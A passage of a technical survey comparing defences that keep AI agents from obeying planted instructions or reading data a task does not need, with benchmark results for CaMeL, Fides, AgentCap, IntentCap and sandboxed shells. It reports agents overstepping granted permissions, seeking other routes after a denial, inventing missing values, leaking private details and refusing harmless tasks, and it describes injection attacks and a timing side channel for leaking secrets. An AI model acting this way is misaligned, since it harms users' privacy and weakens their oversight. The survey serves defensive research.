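Without the wrapper, Sonnet resisted every injection but leaked secrets in two of the 11 malicious requests. MiniMax leaked them in eight of those requests and in three injection trials. The perfect scores with the wrapper are nearly inevitable, like CapSeal's, because a model cannot repeat text it never received. The completion rates are more informative because some tasks needed the secret documents and the agents could still finish them. Sonnet's higher completion rate with the wrapper may not reflect a real improvement, since without it Sonnet often ran out of time or turns and sometimes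 stopped to warn the user about an injection.

Odersky and colleagues also compared writing Scala with calling tools in the usual way. In τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, Scala did slightly better throughout:

| Model | Airline: tools | Airline: Scala | Retail: tools | Retail: Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
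| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems. In τ²-bench, the models had to retry at most 8% of their code snippets after an error. These results are good evidence that writing Scala reduces agents' performance only slightly. They don't show the same for hiding data, because the customer records in τ²-bench came back unwrapped.

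AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, is a better test of that. It plants instructions in the material the agent reads. In the TACIT version, the tools return emails, messages and reviews wrapped. Across two models and 1,926 attack trials, one attack counted as a success under AgentDojo's scoring. The agent booked the hotel the user had asked for, but also quoted a planted review recommending another. The policy allowed the user to see public reviews, so this was not a failure of the type system.

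TACIT does not prevent leaks through timing. A pure function could run longer when a digit in the document is odd, and the agent could time the answer. Each run would leak about one bit, so about 20 runs would be enough to reveal a six-digit code. TACIT also cannot control what an outside command does once it has started. Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox. TACIT does not check whether an answer is right, either. An agent that cannot read the contract cannot notice a bad summary of it, so the user has to check the summary.

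### CaMeL's planner and reader

In 2023, Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, which uses one model to act and another to read. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds on it. CaMeL's main purpose is to stop prompt injection, so it keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design. A planner model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python before it sees any outside material. A reader model, which has no tools, extracts information from that material, and an interpreter runs the program. Suppose the user writes "Tell Bob the meeting is at three. His address is in Priya's email." The planner might write:

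```python
email = read_email(sender="Priya")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(address, "The meeting is at three.")
```

An instruction planted in the email reaches only the reader. It cannot add a line to the program, but it can make the reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments' labels and allows or refuses the call. A policy that requires trusted recipients would refuse to send to the attacker's address because it came from an email. It would refuse Bob's real address for the same reason, so someone would have to confirm it.

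CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such agents, quotes the definition as "tags assigned to each individual value that describe control and data-flow relationships". The labels restrict what the interpreter will do with a value the program already has. They are not capabilities in the object-capability sense, because they do not give their holder access to anything.

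CaMeL assumes that the user's request is honest, whereas TACIT is meant to protect secrets even if the request or the agent's model is hostile. CaMeL's programs are also written in a limited form of Python that doesn't let them define functions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even this limited Python is hard to analyse in advance and recommends a special-purpose language with the labels built into its types.

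With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed more AgentDojo tasks than TACIT in all four settings, including 81.4% of the office tasks to TACIT's 52.9%. The results with Gemini 2.5 Pro were mixed, and CaMeL completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks to TACIT's 64.3%. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems comparable, but that overstates TACIT's performance on the office tasks.

CaMeL can also detect a problem late, because it checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that must approve any decision to disconnect a computer from the network. If the plan omits the approval request, CaMeL may run a long analysis before it blocks the last step. Their extension, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a simplified model of every path it could take and checks the rule before any tool runs. If the check fails, the planner receives an example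 of a path that breaks the rule and tries again. Because the model is simplified, CaMeLoT can reject some safe plans.

### Fides and labels on the agent's context

Fides, a system from Microsoft, uses similar labels but lets the planner look at some results and change its plan. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value a set of permitted readers and a set of possible writers. When the agent combines two values, the labels combine as well:

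```
readers(x with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
writers(x with y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)
```

When two values are combined, only people who may read both may read the result, and anyone who could have written either may have influenced it. Fides gives everything the planner writes the combined label of the planner's whole context, so a single untrusted email in that context would make all the planner's later actions untrusted. To avoid this, Fides stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names.

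Fides applies two main policies. Consequential actions need a trusted context, and information may go only to people allowed to read it. A developer can require either policy or both for a given tool.

Suppose the user asks the agent to read the three latest emails and add any requested meeting to the calendar:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and Fides stores their text in a variable.
2. A reader model answers whether they contain a meeting request. Fides forces the answer to be yes or no.
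3. The planner looks at this answer. If it is yes, it asks the reader to put the date and participants into a second variable.
4. The planner creates the calendar event from that variable without seeing what it contains.

An attacker's email can influence the planner by only one bit, so a policy can reasonably allow the calendar event, although the event could still have a false date. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their main tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

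An ordinary agent based on GPT-4o fell for 152 injections in those tests. Once Fides enforced its policies, none succeeded, but the agent also completed fewer tasks when nobody was attacking it:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | Fides, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
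| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables restored much of the performance lost to the policies, except in travel, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With the stronger model o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some banking tasks require the agent to make payments according to instructions in an untrusted file, so they should fail under these policies.

These tests show little about incidental observation. Fides hid only untrusted values, so the planner could read any secret that came from a trusted source. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, which protects private data without trusting the agent, any model or the user's prompt, and tracks that data from one task to the next. The paper reports that GAAP blocked every disclosure attack tried, with only a small effect on how many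 tasks the agent completed.

### Planning to ask the user less often

When a policy refuses an action, the agent can ask the user to approve it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) try to make these requests less common. Their agent, Prudentia, runs on top of Fides but knows the labels and policies. Before it opens an untrusted variable, it has to explain why it needs to and which actions will follow.

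Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which makes it trusted. For example, an agent that reads an email containing ten tasks may need approval for each one. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten without asking again.

On AgentDojo with o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for Fides. An ordinary agent that asked for approval before every consequential action completed 24.3%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across all tasks it completed, while Fides needed 36.8. Fides completed slightly more tasks when approvals were unlimited, 75.7% compared with Prudentia's 73.2%.

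Prudentia did best in WASP, a test of browser agents on copies of GitLab and Reddit. It showed the planner each page's buttons but hid the text users had written. No attack succeeded, and the agent never had to ask for approval. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. The tasks were to post a comment or vote for a post, much like commenting on issue 745, so the agent didn't need to read what other people had written.

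Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would recognise and refuse an action that came from an injection. Endorsement makes this assumption riskier, because a user who overlooks one planted sentence among the ten jobs approves it along with the rest. With separate approvals, the user would have a second chance to notice something odd.

### When the model obeys every injection

Recent models resist many of the attacks in these benchmarks by themselves. Zhou and colleagues ran four 2026 models on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, and all four resisted every attack with the policies switched off. With the policies on, CaMeL completed only four to six of the 21 tasks, and ELBA, a system that Zhou and colleagues wrote in Haskell, completed eight to ten. Judged on these attacks alone, the policies would greatly reduce the number of tasks completed without preventing any attacks.

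Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a model that always obeys. Whenever part of the agent received a planted instruction, they replaced its task with that instruction. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded, but the agents completed 33% to 44% fewer tasks.

ELBA's policies follow David C's recommendation that an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it has read. ELBA's types can also prevent some wrong answers. When agents compiled bibliographies, ELBA accepted only entries that came directly from a publication database, and none of its 925 citations was wrong. An ordinary agent with web search invented details in 19 of 1,002 citations.

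### After the agent has read the data

Separate agent instances could not solve the case in which a colleague explains in confidence why Thursday is impossible and the agent also has to write to Priya. Labels that record who may read each piece of data can help. The user and the colleague may read the explanation, and the user and Priya may read Priya's messages. Only the user may read a draft based on both, so a policy that allows messages to go only to permitted readers would stop the agent from sending the draft to Priya.

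That is too strict, because Priya has to learn something about when the colleague is free. With Fides, the reader model could read the colleague's message and return one weekday, and a policy could let the agent send it. A choice among five days carries about 2.3 bits, enough to convey "Friday" but not the reason for it. A planted instruction could still change which day the model returns.

Noninterference, the rule that nothing Priya receives may depend on the colleague's message, would forbid even this. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes comparing the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks only what the imaginary one could leak. Suppose the user lets an agent send the calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The agent is still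 secure if it obeys a planted instruction to send the calendar, because an honest request would reveal the same information. It is not secure if the instruction also makes it send a password reset code.

This test needs a plan that is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, but not a list of permitted disclosures for every task. Because the test measures the agent against that plan, the agent can still count as secure if a careless planner decides to send Priya the whole calendar when she only asked about Thursday.

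Dongol also proves that an agent meets this standard if, by the time it first sees untrusted text, it has permanently lost every tool that an injection could use. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the attacker cannot time the agent's messages. Such an agent could summarise Priya's email for the user but could not answer it.

Labels leave gaps too. Costa and colleagues prove that Fides controls the data that tool calls copy, but not what people can infer from which calls the agent makes. If the agent writes to Priya only when the colleague is free, she can infer from not getting an email that the colleague is busy. The labels also have to be correct. For emails, Costa and colleagues suggest treating the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, which would protect the colleague's explanation without anyone having to mark it as confidential. But if the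 colleague had written the explanation in a shared document that Priya can open, the same approach would let the agent repeat it to her.

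## Deciding what a task needs before granting it

A thread view, an seL4 configuration and a list of permitted readers all enforce a decision somebody made earlier about access, even if it was wrong. That decision is hard to get right before an agent starts, because what a task needs often becomes clear only partway through.

To handle the request "find a time to meet Ana next week", an agent needs to know when the user is free. It doesn't need to know what the user is doing the rest of the time unless every hour is taken. Anyone who grants access at the start has to guess whether that will happen.

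A developer can decide what access a task needs by writing a policy before any request arrives, or the user can decide by approving each step. A model can also propose a grant based on the request, which ordinary code then checks.

| Who chooses | Who can be misled | If the grant is too wide | If the grant is too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer, by a wrong guess about what users will ask | Every user's agent has the excess until somebody changes the policy | The agent fails at requests the developer did not foresee |
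| User | The user, by habit or by an unclear prompt | The agent reads whatever the user clicked through | The user gets another prompt |
| Model, with code checking | The model, by a misreading or by planted text | The code accepts any excess its rules permit | The task stops, or the user gets a question |

When a grant is too narrow, the agent stops and somebody usually notices. But an agent that reads too much normally finishes the task anyway, and nobody can take back what it has read. That is a good reason to start with a narrow grant and widen it later, although each widening means someone has to answer a question or wait.

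### Relying on the agent's restraint

It is simpler to give the agent broad access and trust the model to use only what it needs. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this worked on 246 tasks in copies of Reddit, GitLab and a shopping site. Each task came with a chat, email thread or set of notes that contained both information the agent needed and private details it didn't need. In one task, the agent had to comment on a proposed code change using a conversation that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. The tests involved no attacker. A judge model checked whether the private details appeared in anything the agent typed.

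Without special instructions, the agents leaked private details in between 10% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 46% (GPT-4o mini) of tasks. A prompt that explained what to leave out and gave worked examples cut this to between 6% and 18%. Every model then completed slightly fewer tasks, mostly because it refused harmless ones. Having GPT-4o remove the unneeded data beforehand worked poorly.

These results are from 2025, and the models tested are now old. The test also put the private details in the agent's context from the start, so it could measure what agents share but not what they go looking for.

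Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked five models directly whether sharing each detail would be acceptable, and concluded that agents are less careful in practice than their answers suggest. Their comparison appears to contain a mistake, because the "privacy scores" they compared with the answers are identical, for all five models, to the paper's task completion rates. With the privacy scores from their main results, the conclusion holds for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, barely holds for GPT-4 Turbo, and reverses for the two Llama models, which were more careful in practice than their answers suggested.

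*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and recorded what the agents opened as well as what they sent. The user gives the agent a summary containing every value a web form requires except one. The missing value is in records that the agent can open but that the user did not offer, such as the order history in a shopping account. The form's help text also suggests that optional details will be useful. In the runs that completed the task, disclosure averaged about 37%, where 100% means the agent gave away every kind of private detail the test tracked. Some of those details belonged to other people, such as travelling companions. In the job application test, several models invented an email address instead of looking for the real one.

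Cheong and colleagues then listed the permitted sources in the prompt and told the agents to leave unavailable fields blank. Disclosure fell in most scenarios, but the agents still opened other records and completed only about 30% of tasks. The paper treats this as a limit of least privilege, but the instruction is what failed. The agents never had least authority in the object-capability sense, because they could still open every record. Removing access to the other records would have stopped the agents from reading them, but the form would still have lacked a value, so the agents would also have needed a way to ask for it.

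### Asking the user at each step

Asking the user for permission brings back the habit of clicking through prompts, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most commands are harmless.

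In an experiment that gives better evidence, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users may do better because their own files are at stake, which the testers' were not, but that does not explain the decline over a session.

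Unclear prompts make user review less reliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains.

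People also approve unnecessary reading. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group approved every action. A second group saw only the actions a model passed on, which included all seven unneeded ones. The third group started by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or accessing private information.

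| Group | Unneeded actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model filters the prompts | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Own standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

In the group that approved everything, 12 of 34 people let the agent read private messages that the task did not require. The standing rules did not help, largely because participants set 81% of them to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unneeded actions they were asked about. It is unclear why they approved more than the other groups. The study was small, and Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rules group, so the ranking of the groups is less certain than the finding that people approve many actions they did not request.

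Vendors have responded by handing the approvals to a model. Anthropic made its reviewer, auto mode, the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites worse results for it, with 17% of a curated set of overeager actions missed in Anthropic's own testing and up to 81% missed in an outside test. The reviewer mainly targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Newer rules also cover access to secrets, but the reviewer would probably still let an agent look through a calendar it didn't need.

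Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and found that they mostly offer either frequent prompts or a model reviewer that users can barely inspect or control. With one permission set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without requesting approval and wrote that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 research systems, of which only GAAP accounted for users who might want to keep data from the agent's own provider.

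### A policy written in advance

A fixed policy requires no decisions from the user, and the contents of an email cannot create an exception to it. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) implements such a policy for agents that use MCP tools. For each tool, the developer lists the permitted purposes, what the agent must already be entitled to do, and which rights the agent may not hold at the same time. The developer also marks sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment.

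1. The model proposes a tool call and states a purpose.
2. A policy engine checks the call against the developer's rules. It rejects a sensitive argument if the value came only from untrusted text, such as an email the agent has read.
3. If every check passes, the engine issues a signed token for that action and resource. In the banking example, the token for a payment works once and expires after 30 seconds.
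4. A gateway verifies the token and passes the call to the tool.

The token is a capability, but the agent can get a new one with any acceptable request, so the agent's real authority is everything the policy would approve during the session. The model also supplies the stated purpose, which can be false if the model has been misled, so AgentCap relies on its other checks to catch such a call.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo (97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks) and on 1,054 attacks from a similar benchmark, InjecAgent:

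| Test | Attacks succeeding: without | with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack: without | with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

When nobody was attacking, agents completed 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points fewer tasks with AgentCap than without it. Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either targeted only the text of the agent's answer or used a gap in the policy, such as an argument nobody had marked as sensitive.

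The paper also compares AgentCap with Progent, in which the model writes a policy for each task. With GPT-4o and no attacks, agents completed 68.0% of AgentDojo tasks under Progent and 78.4% under AgentCap, because Progent's policies often allowed only the values the model had anticipated. This is some evidence that developers write better policies than models do, but the comparison is biased in AgentCap's favour because its policies came from the benchmark's own task descriptions. A developer of a general assistant has no list of what users will request. The tests also don't measure whether agents read data they didn't need.

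Policies can also be too narrow by accident. AgentCap includes a program that checks policies for contradictions. In a customer-service policy covering only eight rights, it found that the rules for deleting a customer record conflicted, so no agent could ever delete one.

Few organisations write such policies. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, yet only about a quarter named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but rarely reach that point.

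*MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access* (Nair, 2026) describes a product, which Microsoft is previewing, that gives an agent temporary access for an approved task instead of all the permissions of the employee it assists. The product reduces or removes that access when the task ends or changes. Administrators can also use it to find agents with more access than they need. Nair gives no measurements.

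### Showing a tool only when the plan reaches it

A developer can describe the tools and let a program decide which ones the agent needs at each step. Iyer and Suresh Babu call their version risk-aware causal gating (*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, 2026). Each tool has a contract that states which facts the tool needs, which facts it produces and how risky it is. A risky tool also needs an authorisation, which for `send_email` is a confirmed recipient.

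1. The program searches for chains of tools that lead from what the agent has established so far to the goal.
2. It picks the chain with the lowest score. In the tests, each step cost 1, and the risk of a tool was 0, 1 or 4:

```
score = number of steps + λ × total risk of the tools
```

3. It shows the agent only the tools that come next in that chain, and hides a risky one until its authorisation is present. Only a trusted step, such as the user's confirmation, may supply an authorisation.
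4. If nothing is left to show, it offers a tool that can obtain the missing authorisation. If no such tool exists, it stops and asks for help.

A larger λ makes the program accept a longer chain to avoid a risky tool. Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on 182 tasks of their own with a library of 100 tools. Their simulated agent obeyed every planted instruction that named a tool it could see.

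| Tools shown | Risky tools visible per step | Injections succeeding | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Next in the shortest chain, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Causal gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| Causal gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

Seven real models gave the same result: injections never succeeded under causal gating, and succeeded 25% of the time when the program ignored risk. Gating used about 17% more tokens. The researchers built the test so that a quarter of the attacked tasks contained a risky shortcut, which explains the 25%. When they let the attacker forge an authorisation, causal gating also failed 25% of the time.

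The method does less to limit what an agent sees. It hides reading tools that the chain does not require, so an agent answering an email would not get a tool for opening files. But it classes all reading as low risk, and a tool for reading email may open any message. Some of the authorisations are also doubtful. In the benchmark, reading an email supplies the approval to delete it.

In the tests, the program also received each goal in a form it could use, such as `email_sent`. Real users state their goals in sentences, and much of the difficulty lies in translating those sentences into that form.

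### IntentCap's short leases

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, published in September, start from the user's request. Their system, IntentCap, lets a model draft each grant but doesn't trust the draft. A grant takes the form of a lease, a short-lived permission for a particular operation, with set arguments, an expiry time and a limited number of uses. Each part of the lease may come from only one kind of source:

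| Source | What it may fill in |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, the chosen files, the permitted destinations and any approvals |
| Workflow instructions, such as a manual | The steps of the procedure |
| Tool descriptions | The form of the call and the scope of its credentials |
| Results and documents the agent has read | Data values |

Suppose a user selects two PDFs and asks the agent to extract their tables and create one issue in the GitHub repository `org/proj`.

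1. A labeller marks each input by where it came from. A document that the user pasted into the request has an unclear origin, so it may not fill in anything that gives authority.
2. A trusted component reads the selected files, the named repository and any approvals from structured parts of the request. These set the maximum authority for the task.
3. The model drafts a lease to create one issue in `org/proj`, with text drawn from the PDFs. It has to point to the place in the request where the repository's name appears.
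4. A checker, which is ordinary code, confirms that each part came from the right source and that the lease stays within the maximum. A lease may cover fewer files or expire sooner than the user allowed, but it can never add a file, a destination or an approval.
5. The agent creates the issue, which uses up the lease. If it hands part of the work to another agent, that agent gets a narrower lease.

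If hidden text in a PDF gives `attacker/repo` as the repository, the model may copy it into a draft. The checker doesn't find that name in the user's request, so it refuses. It would also refuse if a badly written extraction script mistook a table heading for the repository's name.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from AgentDojo and three other benchmarks, and the checker accepted none that it should have refused. In another replay, it allowed all 3,813 legitimate actions. To test whether separating the sources matters, they merged all four sources into one trusted category, and the checker then accepted 94% of the 3,823 events it should have denied. This strongly supports keeping the sources separate. But a replay tests only how the checker treats recorded actions. Zheng and colleagues have not yet measured how often live attacks succeed or how much delay IntentCap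 adds, and there is no figure for how many tasks an agent completes with it.

The narrowing rule does not fully prevent incidental observation, because it compares a lease with what the user allowed, which can be far more than the task needs. If the user selected "my calendar", a model that makes a mistake or is misled can draft a lease for the whole calendar, and the checker will accept it.

Some systems use a model to judge directly what a task needs, as Chrome's gating function and MINIM's necessity score do. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model answers five questions about a proposed call, including whether the tool is necessary and whether its arguments fit the user's goal, and fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. The rules are predictable, but a wrong answer from the model still leads to a wrong grant. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) derives permission from the wording of the task and is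 stricter about vague requests. If the task refers to something indirectly and the agent has not identified it before making the call, the service blocks the call or asks the user to authorise it.

### Finding a time to meet Ana

Suppose the user types "find a time to meet Ana next week" on Wednesday 2 December 2026. A cautious calendar program could turn the request into this grant:

| Calendar field | Initial grant |
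|---|---|
| User's busy periods, 7 to 11 December, 9:00 to 17:00 | Read |
| Ana's busy periods in the same hours, if she shares them | Read |
| Titles, guests, places and notes | None |
| Any other week | None |
| New events and invitations | None |

Ordinary code can work out the dates, and the hours can come from the user's settings. If the address book contains two Anas, a powerbox shows both to the user, and the agent never sees the address book. The calendar program can merge back-to-back appointments into one busy period, since the agent does not need to know how many there are.

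The agent compares the two sets of busy periods. If both people are free on Wednesday at 11:00, it says so and the task is finished. The user's medical appointment on Monday appeared in its context only as a busy hour.

Now suppose they have no free hour in common. Ana is free on Tuesday at 14:00 and Thursday at 10:00, but the user has something at both times. The agent sees only busy periods, so it cannot tell a job interview from a reminder to water the plants. It should request the titles of those two appointments and nothing else from the calendar. IntentCap's rule would stop the agent from widening its own lease, so the user has to grant the extra access. If the user answers "Thursday can move", the agent doesn't need to see either title.

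The calendar program should write the question itself, naming the two appointments, because a model's explanation of why it needs access could be wrong or could repeat an attacker's argument. So far the agent has read only times, which are unlikely to contain a planted instruction. If it had read an email from Ana first, an instruction in the email could have prompted the request, and the user's answer would be the last safeguard. The user is more likely to read the question carefully if it is the only one that day.

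The agent also needs a clear outcome when access is refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes developers whose agents looked for another way after a denial, and some of the models that Cheong and colleagues tested made up a missing value. If the user says no, the calendar program should let the agent report that it found no common time, and should not leave it another way to get the titles, such as reminder emails in the mailbox.

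Finding a time does not include booking it. If the user replies "book Thursday", the calendar program can treat this as a new request and grant the right to move the user's appointment and create one event at 10:00, with Ana as the only guest.

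## Agents with very general tools

A calendar program can offer busy periods without titles because its developers built it around appointments. Many of the most useful agents work through less specific tools. A shell runs any command the agent types, and control of the screen lets the agent click on anything visible. An agent with a shell running under the user's account could find next week's busy periods by opening the calendar's file on disk, which also contains the titles.

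### The same shell in two places

A shell is a single grant, but through it an agent can reach nearly everything the account can. The table compares a shell on an ordinary desktop with one in a disposable virtual machine, which the user creates for one project and deletes afterwards.

| | Shell running as the user | Same shell in a disposable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Files | All the user's documents, stored mail and key files | The project and the machine's own system files |
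| Browser data | History, cookies and often saved passwords | None, unless someone signs in inside the machine |
| Screen | The whole display, if the system permits capture | The machine's own virtual display, if it has one |
| Devices | Camera, microphone and USB devices, sometimes after a prompt | Only those the user connects |
| Network | The internet, the home network and other programs on the computer | Whatever the machine's settings allow |
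| Access keys | Any that the shell inherits from the program that started it | Only those the user supplies |

The last row is easy to forget. Programmers often keep access keys in environment variables, which each program passes on to the programs it starts. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that an agent's commands receive these keys because nobody removed them. It also compares coding agents with Hardy's compiler. An agent takes instructions from both the person who installed it and whatever document or tool description it read last. It runs shell commands, uses inherited keys and opens network connections with the same authority, whichever of the two prompted the action.

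The shell is the same program in both columns, so an agent given the shell has little authority only if the shell can reach little. Even on a disposable machine, the shell may reach a lot. The project folder may include customer records, or a password that someone deleted from the current version but left in the version history. If the user supplies a key for uploading code, the shell can use it on every project the key covers.

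Current sandboxes often restrict writing more than reading. By default, Anthropic's sandboxed shell can write only in the project folder but can read the entire computer, except for certain directories. According to the documentation, a sandbox must restrict the network as well as files, because a compromised agent could otherwise send out the user's keys. A network rule can keep a private file from an attacker, but if the agent displays the file, its contents still reach the model's provider.

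A restriction on the shell may not cover the agent's other tools. According to the University of Vermont's *claude code permissions sandboxing*, the file settings in Claude Code's sandbox apply to shell commands and every program they start, but not to the built-in file reader, which has separate permission rules. Anthropic's *sandbox environments* explains that users can put all the tools behind one boundary by running the whole agent program in a container or similar enclosure.

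On Linux, *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running coding agents, covers every home directory with an empty one, then adds back a copy of the project, the agent's own folder and the tools for building software. The agent therefore can't see a key that the user saved under an unusual name, which a list of forbidden file names would probably miss. The rest of the file system remains readable, so an operator would have to hide a shared data disk separately.

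*SideKernel* (2026) runs coding agents on a Mac inside a small virtual machine that contains the folder the user started it from. Someone inside the machine can request another file by its path, and the user has to approve the request outside the machine. This is close to a powerbox, except that the request already names the file and the user only accepts or refuses it.

### Removing a tool the shell can replace

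Taking away one of an agent's tools achieves little if the shell can do the same job. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the project. They then worked out which of these three coding agents could bring about in each of their modes, with the user's approval where the mode required it:

| Agent and mode | Has a shell | Possible outcomes |
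|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Build | Yes | 537 |
| OpenCode, Plan | Yes | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | Yes | 552 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | No | 76 |

OpenCode's Plan mode takes away the main agent's file editor but leaves the shell, which can also edit files. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell. Chen and colleagues' scores imply that about 69 of the 76 outcomes still available to Gemini come from its built-in reading tools. Removing the shell therefore prevented most changes, but the agent could still read a lot.

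Codex could cause 599 of the outcomes with full access and 597 when it had to ask for approval. In the mode that asks the user, 279 of the 597 needed a person's agreement. Asking is a real check if the person reads the requests, but Chen and colleagues note that people accept most permission prompts. The study counts possible outcomes regardless of likelihood and weights them equally, so it doesn't measure how much harm each mode would cause in practice.

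### A click has no fixed meaning

A checker can read the program and file names in a shell command such as `cat notes.txt`, although a script can hide what it does. A click such as `click(412, 230)` specifies only a position on the screen. The same click might open Priya's message, delete it or confirm a payment, depending on what the screen shows at that moment.

The agent also needs screenshots to act. For example, it needs one to find the "Reply" button and another after the click to check whether the reply window opened. It receives whatever else those screenshots show, whereas an agent that edits a file with a shell can avoid displaying other files.

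This is awkward for CaMeL, whose planner writes a program before it sees any outside material. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues nevertheless adapted CaMeL to screens in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Their system divides the work between two models:

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes the whole program at once, with branches for the situations it expects.
2. When the program needs to find something on the screen, it asks a separate reader model, which looks at a screenshot and returns a description or a position.
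3. To choose a branch, the program has a model compare the reader's description with a condition the planner wrote in advance.
4. The program clicks or types as the chosen branch directs.

The beginning of a plan for answering Priya might look like this, with simplified function names:

```python
view = look("Is the mail program open?")
if matches(view, "A list of messages is visible"):
    click(find("Latest message from Priya"))
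else:
    click(find("Icon of the mail program"))
    # look again and continue from there
```

The planner never sees Priya's email, so an instruction in it cannot add a step to the program. Misleading content on the screen can still affect which planned branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies on individual tool calls because the effect of a click cannot be determined without knowing what is under the pointer.

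Plans for a screen are much longer than plans for typed tools, which have fixed names and arguments:

| Average per plan | Typed tools (AgentDojo) | Screen (OSWorld) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |

A program that calls `send_email` doesn't have to check whether the mail program is open or whether a cookie banner covers the button. A plan for operating a screen has to cover these cases in advance, and roughly half of its steps are fallbacks that a given run never uses.

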